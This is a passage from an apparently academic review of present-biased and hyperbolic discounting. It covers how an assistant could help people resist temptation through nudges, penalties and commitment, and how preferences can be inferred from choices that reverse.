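Yu and Ho simulated people with k = 1 and k = 10 moving around 1,000 random grids, and both methods improved the results. Nudges needed a much smaller budget, but the designer has to spend it again for each person, whereas one change to the rewards can serve many people. The methods also worked when the designer's goals were opposed to the person's, although they needed a larger budget. Yu and Ho therefore suggest research on rules that limit what designers may change.

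They also ran an experiment with 300 online workers, each of whom played six navigation games on a 10-by-10 grid. Workers could see the rewards only one, two or three squares away. Each worker played the games unchanged, with modified rewards or with nudges.

| Treatment | Average gain over unchanged games | Cost | Gain minus cost | Moves matching the short-sighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | n/a | n/a | n/a | 53.8% |
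| Modified rewards | 142.9 points | 73.7 points | 69.2 points | 54.2% |
| Nudges | 119.2 points | 50.3 points | 68.9 points | 68.7% |

A model of a fully rational planner matched only 33% to 46% of moves, so modelling the workers' limits helped. But the experiment didn't test hyperbolic discounting. The workers were short-sighted because the game hid distant rewards, and they changed course because new rewards came into view, not because their preferences reversed. The experiment shows evidence that this kind of design can influence real people, but provides little evidence about whether it can prevent preference reversals.

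### A detour the person will accept

*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) studies an AI that has to learn k while it helps a person. At each step the AI proposes an action, and the person either allows it or overrides it. Overriding carries a penalty for the person, such as the effort of taking the wheel of a self-driving car. The AI never removes any of the person's options.

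In their example, the person wants to eat at a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. From a distance, the person expects to resist the doughnuts. If the AI drives past the shop, the person overrides it, so the AI may do better to take a route that is two steps longer and avoids the shop.

The person overrides the AI if they would lose more by accepting its proposal than by overriding it. The example of the 60 and the 100 shows why an early detour is easier to accept. At the shop, walking on is worth 26.7 less to the person than taking the 60. Three steps earlier, they plan to wait for the 100, which is worth 16.7 by the direct route and 12.5 by a detour two steps longer, so they lose only 4.2 by accepting the detour. If they would lose between 4.2 and 26.7 by overriding, they will accept the detour but won't let the AI take them past the shop.

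Çelikok and colleagues gave the AI a range of possible values for k and the penalty for overriding. In their simulations, people with k of 2 or more gave in to the doughnuts, and those with k of 0.5 or less did not. When k was high and the penalty was moderate, the AI first tried the direct route and the person overrode it. The AI then updated its beliefs and took the detour in later episodes. When the penalty was very small, the person rejected the detour too, and the AI could not help.

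The simulated person assumes that the AI will do what they want from the next step on, and doesn't foresee that their preferences will change. Çelikok and colleagues calculated this person's values by averaging separately optimised exponential values, which can overstate the value of later choices. With exact values, the AI would probably still learn to take the detour, because the person would still underestimate the temptation from far away, but the ranges of k and override cost might shift. These simulations don't show that the AI's planning method works on real people.

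### Deadlines, penalties and longer tasks

An assistant can also help by changing the structure of a task. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a task as a graph in which points are stages of progress and arrows are pieces of work, each requiring some amount of effort. At each stage, a naive present-biased person with δ = 1 looks for the route to the goal that seems to take the least effort.

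In one example, a student with β = ½ has three weeks to finish two projects and receives a reward of 16 for completing the course. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both.

| Week | The student's cheapest plan | Perceived cost | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing now, then one project a week | 1 + ½(4 + 4) = 5 | Does nothing |
| 2 | Nothing now, then both projects | 1 + ½(9) = 5.5 | Does nothing |
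| 3 | Both projects now | 9 | Quits, because the reward is worth only 8 |

If the instructor requires the first project by the end of week 2, the student does it, because the perceived effort of 4 + ½(4) = 6 is less than 8. In week 3 the second project takes an effort of only 4, so the student finishes. This deadline could never help an exponential discounter, who would either keep to the original plan or never start.

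A larger reward can be a poor substitute for a deadline. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) describes a girl with β = ⅓ who is offered 1 euro to wash the family car. The job costs i/50 on day i. She always prefers to leave it until tomorrow, and on day 50 she gives up. With a deadline on day 16, she washes the car that day at a cost of 0.32, just under the 0.33 that the euro is worth to her. With a larger reward but no such deadline, she still puts the job off until the last permitted day, when it costs the most.

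Choosing which options to remove is difficult in large tasks. In *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*, Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) prove that this problem is NP-hard, as is finding the smallest total reward to place along the route. Albers and Kraft prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always choose removals that bring the required reward within a factor of √n/4 of the minimum, where n is the number of stages. For a task with 400 stages, that factor is 5. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) studies how to remove options so that the person also completes particular pieces of work.

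Penalties are more manageable. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2017) explains that finding the best ones is also NP-hard, but an efficient algorithm can find penalties that need at most twice the minimum reward. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning*, extend this to a designer who knows only a range for β. Penalties that work for every β in the range need at most twice the reward required for the hardest single value. If β can also change during the task, this limit rises to 1 plus the ratio of the largest β to the smallest.

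An assistant may not need a precise estimate of β. Kleinberg and Oren prove that, as β goes from 0 to 1, the number of different routes people take is at most the number of arrows in the graph, so the assistant only has to find which of a limited number of ranges contains the person's β. Near the edge of a range, though, a tiny error can change the prediction completely. In an example from Albers and Kraft's 2017 paper, a runner with β just below ½ chooses an easy training routine, keeps to it and finishes the race. A less biased runner, with β just above ½, starts a harder routine, switches halfway and then gives up. A penalty of half a unit for switching is enough to make both finish.

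Sophisticated people need different help from naive people. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a sophisticated person who has to reach a goal never incurs more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost, while a naive person's cost can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When the task is to collect rewards, a naive person always collects at least a fraction β of the best total, but a sophisticated person may collect almost nothing. Removing a small, well-chosen fraction of the options greatly improves the sophisticated person's worst case.

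The same paper proves that offering a sophisticated person a larger reward can backfire. Suppose someone with β = ½ can enrol on a course at a cost of 11, then do the work either early at a cost of 12 or in the last week at a cost of 20. If the reward is 36, they know they would give up in the last week, because the cost of 20 would exceed the discounted reward of 18. They would therefore do the work early. Enrolling has a perceived cost of 11 + ½(12) = 17, which is less than 18, so they enrol. If the reward is 41, they know they would do the work in the last week, so they would put it off. Enrolling then has a perceived cost of 11 + ½(20) = 21, which is more than the discounted reward of 20.5, so they don't enrol.

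### Targets and the timing of rewards

Akagi and Kurashima derive formulas for when a person working towards a target will give up, and they allow δ to be below 1. In the two-day task described earlier, with a reward of R, the person starts working towards a target of θ hours if

R ≥ θ² / (δ(1 + βδ)),

and continues on the second day if

R ≥ θ² / (βδ(1 + βδ)²).

For six hours' work with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, a reward of 24 is enough to make the person start, but they need 32 to finish. The earlier reward of 28 lies between the two, so they start and then give up.

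Some rewards have this effect whenever β(1 + βδ) is below 1, which means β is below about 0.62 when δ = 1 and below about 0.73 when δ = 0.5. A person who discounts the distant future more steeply is therefore more likely to be the kind who abandons tasks.

An assistant can also split the task and its reward into parts. Suppose it has 28 units of reward to give over the two days, with δ = 1. It can set one target for both days, or a target for each day with a reward of 14 the day after.

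| Person's β | Most work with one reward | Most work with two rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 0.2 | 2.8 hours | 3.3 hours |

Splitting the reward helps the more biased person because it stops them from leaving most of the work until the second day. For the less biased person, that benefit is too small to make up for losing the freedom to spread the work. Akagi and Kurashima give an efficient algorithm for longer tasks. They find that within the range of values researchers have estimated for people, the best split depends heavily on δ.

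These recommendations may not apply to hyperbolic discounters. Akagi and Kurashima compare their results with those of a continuous-time model by Akagi, Kim and Kurashima (2025) that discounts by 1/(1 + kt). In that model, splitting the reward as finely as possible is always best, and unreachable targets never get more work out of people. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, such targets work best when β is low and δ is high. Akagi and Kurashima don't know why the models' results differ, and nobody has yet tested which model leads to better advice for real people. Knowing that a person tends to reverse their choices is therefore not enough for an assistant to choose a reward schedule.

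### When is commitment worth having?

Commitment differs from a bonus or a nudge because the person can choose it themselves, before they are tempted. The person with k = 1 might give up the 60 in advance so that they have to wait for the 100. The value of this depends on how far away the 60 is and on what they expect to do when it arrives.

| Steps until the 60 | Value of the 60 | Value of the 100 | Gain from removing the 60, sophisticated | Gain from removing the 60, naive |
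|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.86 | 4.35 | 1.49 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.45 | 7.69 | 2.24 | 0 |
| 6 | 8.57 | 11.11 | 2.54 | 0 |
| 3 | 15.0 | 16.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 25.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |

The sophisticated person knows that they will take the 60 if they can, so they gain the difference between the two values by having it removed. The naive person expects to wait anyway and sees no benefit in removing it. Two steps before the 60, the sophisticated person no longer gains anything, and one step before it, both would refuse to have it removed. The assistant therefore has to offer commitment before the switching point t*.

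A quasi-hyperbolic person would still want to commit one step before the 60, because their preference doesn't switch until the smaller reward is available. An assistant that is unsure which model fits should make the offer early, because that works in both cases.

Even a small fee shortens the period in which the sophisticated person will commit. If removing the 60 costs 2 units, payable immediately, they will pay only between 4 and 12 steps ahead. If they can buy the commitment at any time, they will wait until 4 steps ahead, because a later fee feels smaller. Someone who slightly misjudges the switching point could wait too long.

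The naive person won't give up anything for a commitment, but they don't object to a free one. An assistant could ask three steps ahead whether it may remove the 60, and the person would have no reason to refuse unless agreeing was even slightly inconvenient.

Uncertainty also reduces the demand for commitment. Suppose the 100 might never arrive, and the person will find out before choosing. Three steps ahead, removing the 60 is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the 100 is below 10%, since 90% of 16.67 is 15. A person who refuses to commit may therefore understand their impatience but want to keep a fallback.

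A commitment can also leave the 60 available but impose a fine for taking it. This works if the fine is more than 26.7, because the 60 minus the fine is then worth less than the 33.3 at which the person will value the 100. A smaller fine can do harm. Suppose a partially naive person believes that their k will be 0.4 when they reach the choice. They expect to value the 100 at 55.6 then, so they think a fine of 10 will be enough to make them wait. They sign up, but then value the 100 at only 33.3 when they reach the choice, so they take the 60 and pay the fine.

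### Why an exponential model misses the value of commitment

An exponential discounter never gains from removing an option, however far away the rewards are. If they prefer the 100, they will wait for it anyway, and if they prefer the 60, removing it makes them worse off.

Moore and colleagues left open how an AI could plan for commitment when its model of the person leaves out replanning. Their substitute discount factor for k = 1 is 0.5, which makes the 100 worth 25 when the 60 becomes available. Three steps before then, an AI using this model calculates that the person would lose (60 − 25)/8 ≈ 4.4 units if the 60 were removed, so it predicts that they would refuse. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter would gain 1.67 units from the removal and accept.

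The exponential model can still predict what happens if the AI removes the 60 without asking, since the person then has to wait. This makes it good enough for planning restrictions the AI imposes, but not for predicting which restrictions people will choose. An AI that relied on this model and needed people's consent would offer too few restrictions.

Using a different exponential factor at each distance doesn't solve the problem. Three steps ahead, the factor of 0.816 correctly gives a preference for the 100, but an exponential agent with that factor also expects to wait later, so it sees no benefit in committing. To get the right answer, the AI has to combine the person's present preference with a separate prediction of what they will do at the shop. Yu and Ho's two-index value function represents the two separately.

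Researchers who model learning in the brain ran into the same difficulty. *Don't Let Me Do That!* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2012) reviews the pair's 2010 tests of four learning models designed to discount hyperbolically. An agent could go to a state with a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, or to a state that offered only the larger one. Only their 2009 averaging model, which discounts hyperbolically over several steps, learned to avoid the choice. The other three discount hyperbolically only in special cases, such as over a single step.

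This result may depend on details of the models. *Discounting of reward sequences* reports unpublished simulations in which one of the unsuccessful models also learned to commit after a small change to how it represented the reward.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish point out that an agent could learn to commit without foreseeing its own reversal, because avoiding the choice has led to better results in the past. A person could also act like a sophisticated agent out of habit. They also predict that the timing of a commitment offer matters mostly for impulsive people, who will reject commitment shortly before the choice but want it strongly if it is offered early enough.

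Kurth-Nelson and Redish's warning about measurement is more of a problem for assistants. They compared two people whose choices both gave a fitted k of about 1, and calculated whether each would commit now to $150 in seven days instead of $100 in six. The fitted hyperbola values these at about $18.75 and $14.29, so it predicts that both people would commit. When they used each person's measured discount curve instead, they predicted that only one would. The value of commitment is a small difference between two heavily discounted amounts, so small errors in the curve can reverse the prediction.

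### Who commits, and does it help?

In laboratory experiments, commitment often helps people wait. In *Restricting Temptations*, which compares tasks with equal rewards and delays, people chose the larger, later reward more often when they could commit to it than when they had to resist the smaller one by willpower. More impulsive people benefited more, although they also had more room to improve. PsyPost's *Precommitment can lead to healthier food choices under stress, study finds* describes a similar benefit.

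People can commit without expecting to give in. *Conquering the inner couch potato* considers whether they commit because removing the easy option makes a difficult one more attractive, since choosing it no longer means giving anything up. If so, an assistant that assumed everyone who asks for commitment expects to change their mind would overestimate how sophisticated people are.

One way to test this is to see whether people commit more when they are more likely to reverse. *Frontopolar theta oscillations link metacognition with prospective decision making* describes a task in which a participant could, for example, commit now to receiving 10 Swiss francs in 68 days, or wait 28 days and then choose between 7 francs that day and 10 francs 40 days later. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals* used a similar task with smokers and non-smokers.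 Non-smokers committed more often when their own discounting implied a higher risk of reversal, though the estimate was imprecise. Smokers were significantly less sensitive to this risk, although they did not commit less often overall. If this holds more widely, some of the people who most need commitment won't ask for it at the right times.

In *Uncommitted Commitment*, Yi, Milhorn and colleagues (2019) also studied smokers, whose high discount rates should make reversals common. They piloted a strategy that aims to prevent reversals without binding people completely. Such a strategy may suit an assistant better than removing options, because the person can still change their mind for a good reason.

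Evidence from field studies is mixed. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) offered customers of a Philippine bank a savings account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or amount they had chosen, and 28% opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. Women whose answers to questions about money suggested present bias were more likely to open an account, as we would expect if some of them foresaw their reversals.

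Carrera and colleagues (2022) found much weaker targeting in an experiment on gym attendance. Many people accepted contracts that penalised them for going too rarely, and the contracts increased attendance. But about half of them also accepted contracts that penalised them for going too often, which makes little sense for someone trying to overcome present bias. Take-up was only weakly related to measured present bias or people's awareness of it, and information that made people more aware of their bias reduced take-up. Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering the contracts left people worse off on balance, and that paying people for each visit could raise attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

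How an assistant offers commitment can matter too. *Save More Today or Tomorrow* (Reiff, Dai and colleagues, 2023) studied invitations to commit to saving at a later date. Such invitations can backfire when they make saving seem less urgent, as UCLA Anderson Review's *Lack of Urgency Can Undermine a Popular Behavioral Nudge* explains. An assistant that offers a choice between starting now and later might therefore discourage people who would have started immediately.

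Studies may disagree partly because of how researchers measure self-knowledge. Coutts and Toussaert (2025) point out that most studies ask people for a single prediction of what they will do, which hides any uncertainty. They designed an experiment to test whether people's uncertainty about their own reversals explains when they want commitment and when they want flexibility. An assistant could ask people how likely they think they are to give in and what might give them a good reason to change their plans.

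## What can an assistant infer about a person's goals from choices that reverse?

An assistant can learn a good deal from a reversal if its model of the person allows for one. If the model assumes consistent preferences, the assistant may conclude that the person wants whatever tempts them most often. Even with the right model, choices made at the moment of temptation may not show whether the person wants to resist. If the assistant learns that the person does, it still has to decide which of their conflicting preferences to serve.

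### Inferring rewards from actions

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer records a person's states and actions, assumes a model of how the person gets from rewards to actions, and looks for the rewards that make those actions most likely. The usual model is an exponential discounter who chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(αQ), where Q is the action's Q-value. This person usually picks the better action, and makes fewer mistakes when α is larger. Economists independently developed nearly the same method, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but they attribute the apparent mistakes to rewards that the observer can't see. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

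### How a consistent-agent model misreads a reversal

Suppose a person with k = 1 values a doughnut at 60 units and a meal at a vegetarian café at 100. One doughnut shop is four steps away. In the other direction, a second doughnut shop is five steps away, and the café is two steps past it. At the start, the nearer doughnut is worth 60/5 = 12, the further one 60/6 = 10 and the café 100/8 = 12.5. A naive person therefore sets out for the café. When they reach the second shop, the doughnut is worth 60 and the café only 33.3, so they stop for the doughnut.

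No exponential discounter would deliberately walk past the first doughnut branch and then stop at the second. Let the doughnut be worth d and the café c, with a discount factor γ below 1. The second branch sells the same doughnut a step later, so passing the first makes sense only if the person is heading for the café. That requires cγ^7 ≥ dγ^4, or cγ³ ≥ d. Stopping at the second branch makes sense only if d ≥ cγ². These conditions can't both hold, because γ³ is less than γ².

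A model that assumes the person is consistent therefore has to treat one of the two actions as a mistake. Either the person wanted a doughnut and missed the nearer shop, or they wanted the café and stopped by accident. If the person often stops for doughnuts, the model will favour the explanation that they like doughnuts best.

*Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* demonstrates this mistake in a simulation. The simulated people combine an impulsive system, which likes doughnuts, with a deliberate one, which values a doughnut at −1 and a kale smoothie at +1. The consistent-agent model was given 50 paths from every starting point and the true discount rates, but it still inferred that these people wanted doughnuts, because those who started near a doughnut ate it. An assistant that relied on this result would give a doughnut to someone whose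 deliberate system would prefer nothing to a doughnut.

### A model that allows for reversals

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman replaced the consistent agent with one that may be naive or sophisticated. The value of action a in state s, at a delay of n steps from the present, is

EU(s, a, n) = U(s, a)/(1 + kn) + E[EU(s′, a′, n + 1)],

where U is the undiscounted reward. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(αEU). As in the noiseless recursions given earlier, a naive agent expects to choose the next action a′ using the delay n + 1, and a sophisticated agent expects to use a delay of 0. Both use n = 0 when they act.

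The observer starts with a range of possible rewards, values of k, noise levels and agent types, then uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations best explain the observed path. In the doughnut example, if the observer knows that k = 1, the person is naive and the doughnut is worth 60, then setting out for the café means that c/8 is more than 12. Stopping on the way means that c/3 is less than 60, so the café must be worth between 96 and 180 units.

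If the observer doesn't know k, the same two conditions become

60(1 + 7k)/(1 + 4k) < c < 60(1 + 2k).

Both conditions can hold only if k is above 1/8, and then the café must be worth more than 75. So if a naive person chooses without noise, a single reversal shows that they value the café more than the doughnut, even though they ate the doughnut. Evans and colleagues likewise found in their own grid that, if the agent was naive, the café had to be worth more than the doughnut, but not so much more that the agent would have resisted the doughnut.

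The same path can have more than one explanation. In one example, the agent reaches the café by a long route that avoids the doughnut shop on the direct path. The agent may be sophisticated and avoiding temptation. But if the route also leads towards a noodle shop that is closed, the agent may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model assigns a probability to each explanation.

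Observing several trips helps an assistant infer a person's goals. In a set of three episodes, the agent chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model that allowed for time inconsistency gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and a higher probability if it assumed that random mistakes were rare. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

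Evans and colleagues then compared the model with human judges. After 120 people saw evidence that the agent preferred the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation of the doughnut stop and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the long route. Other participants, who had not seen that evidence, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also gave temptation a lower probability in this case, because temptation explains the path only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

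Fifty people judged the three episodes, and 54% of them thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is not clearly a majority. The result does suggest that many people don't simply count choices, since the agent chose the doughnut shop in two of the three episodes. But people can misread each other, so agreement with human judges doesn't prove that an inference is correct, and Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

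### Learning the bias from data

A modeller who assumes hyperbolic discounting may be assuming the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, misjudges how long it will take and ends up working through the night. A modeller who considers only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing at night. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to use people's behaviour to learn how they plan.

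An assistant can't infer a person's goals from choices that reverse without assuming something about how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that any rewards are consistent with any behaviour if there are no limits on how the person might plan. For example, the person might ignore their rewards and always do what the observer saw them do. An observer can't even tell from behaviour alone whether someone is pursuing a goal well or pursuing the opposite goal as badly as possible.

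Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and trained a neural network to imitate that planning. One version of their method learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others. Another version had no known rewards, so it started from a network trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together. The simulated people moved around random 14-by-14 grids. The table shows the reward an optimal planner could earn using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

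| Simulated person | Network assumes noisy rationality | Network learned from known rewards | Network learned without known rewards | Exact planner that assumes optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 74% | 91% | 88% | 96% |
| Sophisticated | 77% | 92% | 88% | 97% |
| Naive, with noise | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Sophisticated, with noise | 75% | 99% | 77% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 types | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

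On average, learning how people plan worked better than assuming they were noisily rational. But the network was an imperfect planner. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner scored 98%, while the learned networks scored 86% to 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning the bias.

The table supports that conclusion only for people who never choose at random. The exact planner did well on noiseless hyperbolic discounters even though it assumed no bias, perhaps because the random grids rarely placed a serious temptation on the way to the best reward. It did badly on four of the six noisy types, including noisy people with no bias, for whom it scored 9%. The comparison didn't include an exact planner that allowed for noise, which might have been the strongest competitor. For noisy naive people, the network that learned without known rewards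 was no better than one that assumed noisy rationality. To learn someone's biases, an assistant therefore needs some tasks in which it already knows what the person wants.

### What newer methods add

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, tested a more flexible model on real people. They inferred a reward together with how far ahead a person plans, which can vary between situations. They trained several planners that share one reward but sum it over different numbers of steps, and used a separate network to estimate how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

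Researchers predicted the actions of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Their method was 65% accurate for crossing and 72% for overtaking, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. The rewards it inferred were consistent with the standard method's, so the improvement seems to have come from a better model of planning rather than a different account of what people wanted. Limited foresight can also cause reversals, but participants didn't have to state a plan that the researchers could compare with their actions.

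*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops another common assumption, that the person's policy stays the same while the observer watches. This matters for reversals because naive people may become more sophisticated with experience. Someone who starts taking the long route around the doughnut shop may have the same rewards and the same k as before, but know themselves better. With a method that assumes a fixed policy, the observer would have to attribute the change to something else, such as noise.

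### What unlimited observation leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that an assistant may be unable to work out what a person wants, even after watching them choose at the shop so many times that it knows exactly how often they take the sooner reward. This can be true even if the assistant also knows that the person is naive and that k = 1.

Inferring goals from choices is difficult because, under the usual choice rule, the probability of each action depends only on the differences between Q-values. Two sets of rewards that produce the same differences are therefore indistinguishable. For example, someone choosing between 60 units now and 100 units two steps later can behave just like someone choosing between 35 and 25.

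| | 60 now or 100 later | 35 now or 25 later |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the sooner reward at the moment of choice | 60 | 35 |
| Value of the later reward at the moment of choice | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| Difference | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Preference ten steps ahead | Later (7.69 against 5.45) | Sooner (3.18 against 1.92) |
| Best choice for an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 | Later (81 against 60) | Sooner (35 against 20.3) |

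The sooner reward is 25 units lower in the right-hand column, and the later reward is 75 units lower. These changes cancel out at the moment of choice because the person then gives the later reward a third of its full weight. The assistant will see the same behaviour, however long it watches, whether the person is giving in to temptation or taking the reward they would prefer however far in advance they chose.

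Skalse and Abate turn this example into a general theorem. Suppose two discount functions differ at some delay short enough to occur in a task with a given number of states. Then there is a task in which, for every set of rewards, a second set produces the same behaviour in a person with one discount function but different behaviour in a person with the other. The theorem holds for resolute, naive and sophisticated people, and for any amount of noise. If the observed person doesn't discount exponentially, the two sets can also lead to different best policies for any exponential discounter.

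That theorem guarantees only that a troublesome task exists. Another of their theorems covers almost every task, but only if the two discount functions have different ratios d(1)/d(0). This ratio is the weight on a reward one step away, which is 1/(1 + k) for a hyperbolic discounter and γ for an exponential one. The theorem also requires that the task end within a fixed number of steps and that the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end.

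Joining a club illustrates the role of this ratio. Suppose joining brings a reward immediately and a fee one step later.

| Joining reward | Fee one step later | Value with k = 1 | Value with γ = 0.9 | Value with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 20 | 32 | 4 | −8.8 | 4 |

A person with k = 1 is equally likely to join in either case, so an observer can't tell which case is true. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 should join in one case and stay away in the other. With γ = 0.5, which matches the person's discount weight for a one-step delay, the ambiguity does no harm.

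Moore and colleagues use the same factor, 0.5, as their substitute for k = 1, so it avoids this problem. It doesn't avoid the problem at the shop, because 0.5² is 1/4 while the person's weight at two steps is 1/3. An exponential agent with that factor would value 60 now above 100 two steps later by 35, but would value 35 now above 25 two steps later by only 28.75.

These results matter less if the assistant is only predicting the same person's choices in the same task, because either set of rewards gives the right prediction. They matter when the assistant plans with a different discount function or changes the task, for instance by offering to remove the sooner reward. The theorems also prove only that alternative rewards exist, not that anyone is likely to have them, and background knowledge could rule some out.

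### When the discounting is unknown too

The assistant also has to estimate how the person discounts. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic people. They prove that for any values of β and δ, some set of rewards fits all the observed choice probabilities exactly, so an observer can assume any amount of present bias, including none, and still fit the data.

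Economists can narrow the possible values of β and δ by assuming that some change in a person's situation affects future rewards but not current ones. Abbring and colleagues show that two such assumptions leave only a limited number of pairs. Even then, with realistic amounts of data, economists can estimate the product βδ much more precisely than either number alone. A person with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9 gives a reward one step away a weight of 0.54, and so does a person with β = 0.9 and δ = 0.6. They make the same choices between a reward now and one at the next step, but the person with the lower β is much more prone to reversals.

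Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, proves that when a task has a deadline, an observer can recover a sophisticated person's β, δ and rewards from how the person's choice probabilities change over time. Abbring and colleagues' negative result allows the rewards to change in every period, so Tsubota's method must rule out at least some such changes. That restriction may be reasonable for a monthly bill but not for food, because hunger changes what a meal is worth.

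### Which further data would help?

The most direct remedy is to observe the same choice further in advance. Ten steps ahead, the person with rewards of 60 and 100 tends to choose the later one, and the person with rewards of 35 and 25 tends to choose the sooner one. The assistant has to check that nothing else changed between the two choices, since new information or a sudden need for cash can also make people switch.

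An easier method is to ask people what they plan to do. A naive person will sincerely say that they intend to wait, which distinguishes them from someone who wants the sooner reward all along. If they then repeatedly take the sooner reward, random mistakes become an unlikely explanation. However, people may say what sounds respectable instead of what they actually plan.

Abbring and colleagues suggest using people's willingness to restrict their later choices as evidence. Ten steps ahead, a sophisticated person with a sooner reward of 60 and a later reward of 100 gains 2.24 units from removing the sooner reward, while one with a sooner reward of 35 and a later reward of 25 loses 1.26. A naive person with rewards of 60 and 100 would gain just as much, but they expect to wait anyway, so their refusal to pay for commitment doesn't show that they want the 60. Accepting commitment isn't conclusive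 either, since many people in the gym experiment also accepted contracts to go less often.

### Which preference should the assistant serve?

Suppose the assistant has gathered this extra data and knows that the rewards are 60 and 100. The person prefers the 100 when both are far off and the 60 when it is close. Better inference can't settle which preference matters more. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* points out that anyone who uses a hyperbolic model to judge whether help made a person better off has to decide which period's self to consider. The paper's own model gives a clear answer only because it assumes that the deliberate system's goals are the person's true goals.

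O'Donoghue and Rabin take a long-run view in *Doing It Now or Later*, judging outcomes from a point before any of the choices, when nothing is immediate. For a quasi-hyperbolic person, this means dropping β. A hyperbolic discounter has no β to drop, but Skalse and Abate prove that one who compares two policies from far enough ahead will prefer the one that earns more undiscounted reward. The long-run view therefore favours the 100.

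The best argument for this view is that the person agrees with it at almost every other time. From three or more steps away, they want to wait, and they would want the same for any similar choice in the future. They prefer the 60 only when it is about to arrive. The 60 has not improved by then, so it is hard to see why that preference should outweigh all the others.

However, the long-run view can require a lot of patience. Suppose a person must choose between 60 units and 61 units ten steps later. With k = 1, they prefer the 61 only when the 60 is more than 599 steps away. Under the long-run view, they should still wait for the 61, even though most tasks are too short for them ever to prefer it.

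A more cautious approach is to call one outcome better than another only if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the alternative. This is the Pareto criterion, which economists normally apply to different people. It lets the assistant rank some outcomes without deciding which self is the real one. For example, the naive agent's wasted gym membership ranks below not joining, because it was worse by the agent's weights at sign-up and no better by its weights afterwards.

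Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, reach a similar position without supposing that a person consists of several selves. They call option A better than option B if the person never chooses B when both are available, in any of the situations the analyst includes. The analyst may exclude choices the person made while misunderstanding the options, if there is evidence of the misunderstanding. This lets the assistant disregard some impulsive choices without treating them all as errors.

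Neither criterion ranks the 60 and the 100, because the person sometimes chooses each. O'Donoghue and Rabin object that under the Pareto criterion, one slightly affected self can block a large gain for the others. For example, if the later reward were 179 units, the self at the moment of choice would value it at 59.7 and still prefer the 60. The Pareto criterion therefore doesn't rank waiting above taking the 60, even though ten steps earlier the person values the 179 at 13.8 and the 60 at only 5.5.

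The assistant can't resolve the matter by a vote among the selves either, because the result depends on how far ahead it starts counting. If it starts ten steps ahead, eight selves want the 100 and two want the 60. If it starts two steps ahead, none wants the 100.

One view is that the assistant should respect what the person wants when they act. By then the person knows things they couldn't have known in advance, such as how hungry they are or whether they need the money. Strotz's work also supports this view, since he argued that people need not follow an old plan merely because it was once the best. The assistant could also be wrong, because fitted discount curves predict people's reversals poorly. If it stops the person from taking the 60, it may never find out that they had a good reason to take it.

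But people also make choices in advance. If a sophisticated person asks ten steps ahead to have the 60 removed, that is their choice at the time, and honouring it means overruling what they will want later. The view works best as a rule against imposing restrictions the person hasn't asked for, and it can't settle whether the assistant should release someone from a commitment they requested.

| View | Which reward is better? | What the assistant should do |
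|---|---|---|
| Long-run | The 100 | Help the person wait, and offer to remove the 60 early |
| Pareto, counting every self | No ranking | Make only changes to which no self objects |
| Bernheim and Rangel | No ranking, unless there is a reason to leave out some choices | Look for evidence that the person misunderstood the options |
| Choice at the time | The 60, if the person takes it | Leave the 60 available unless the person has asked otherwise |

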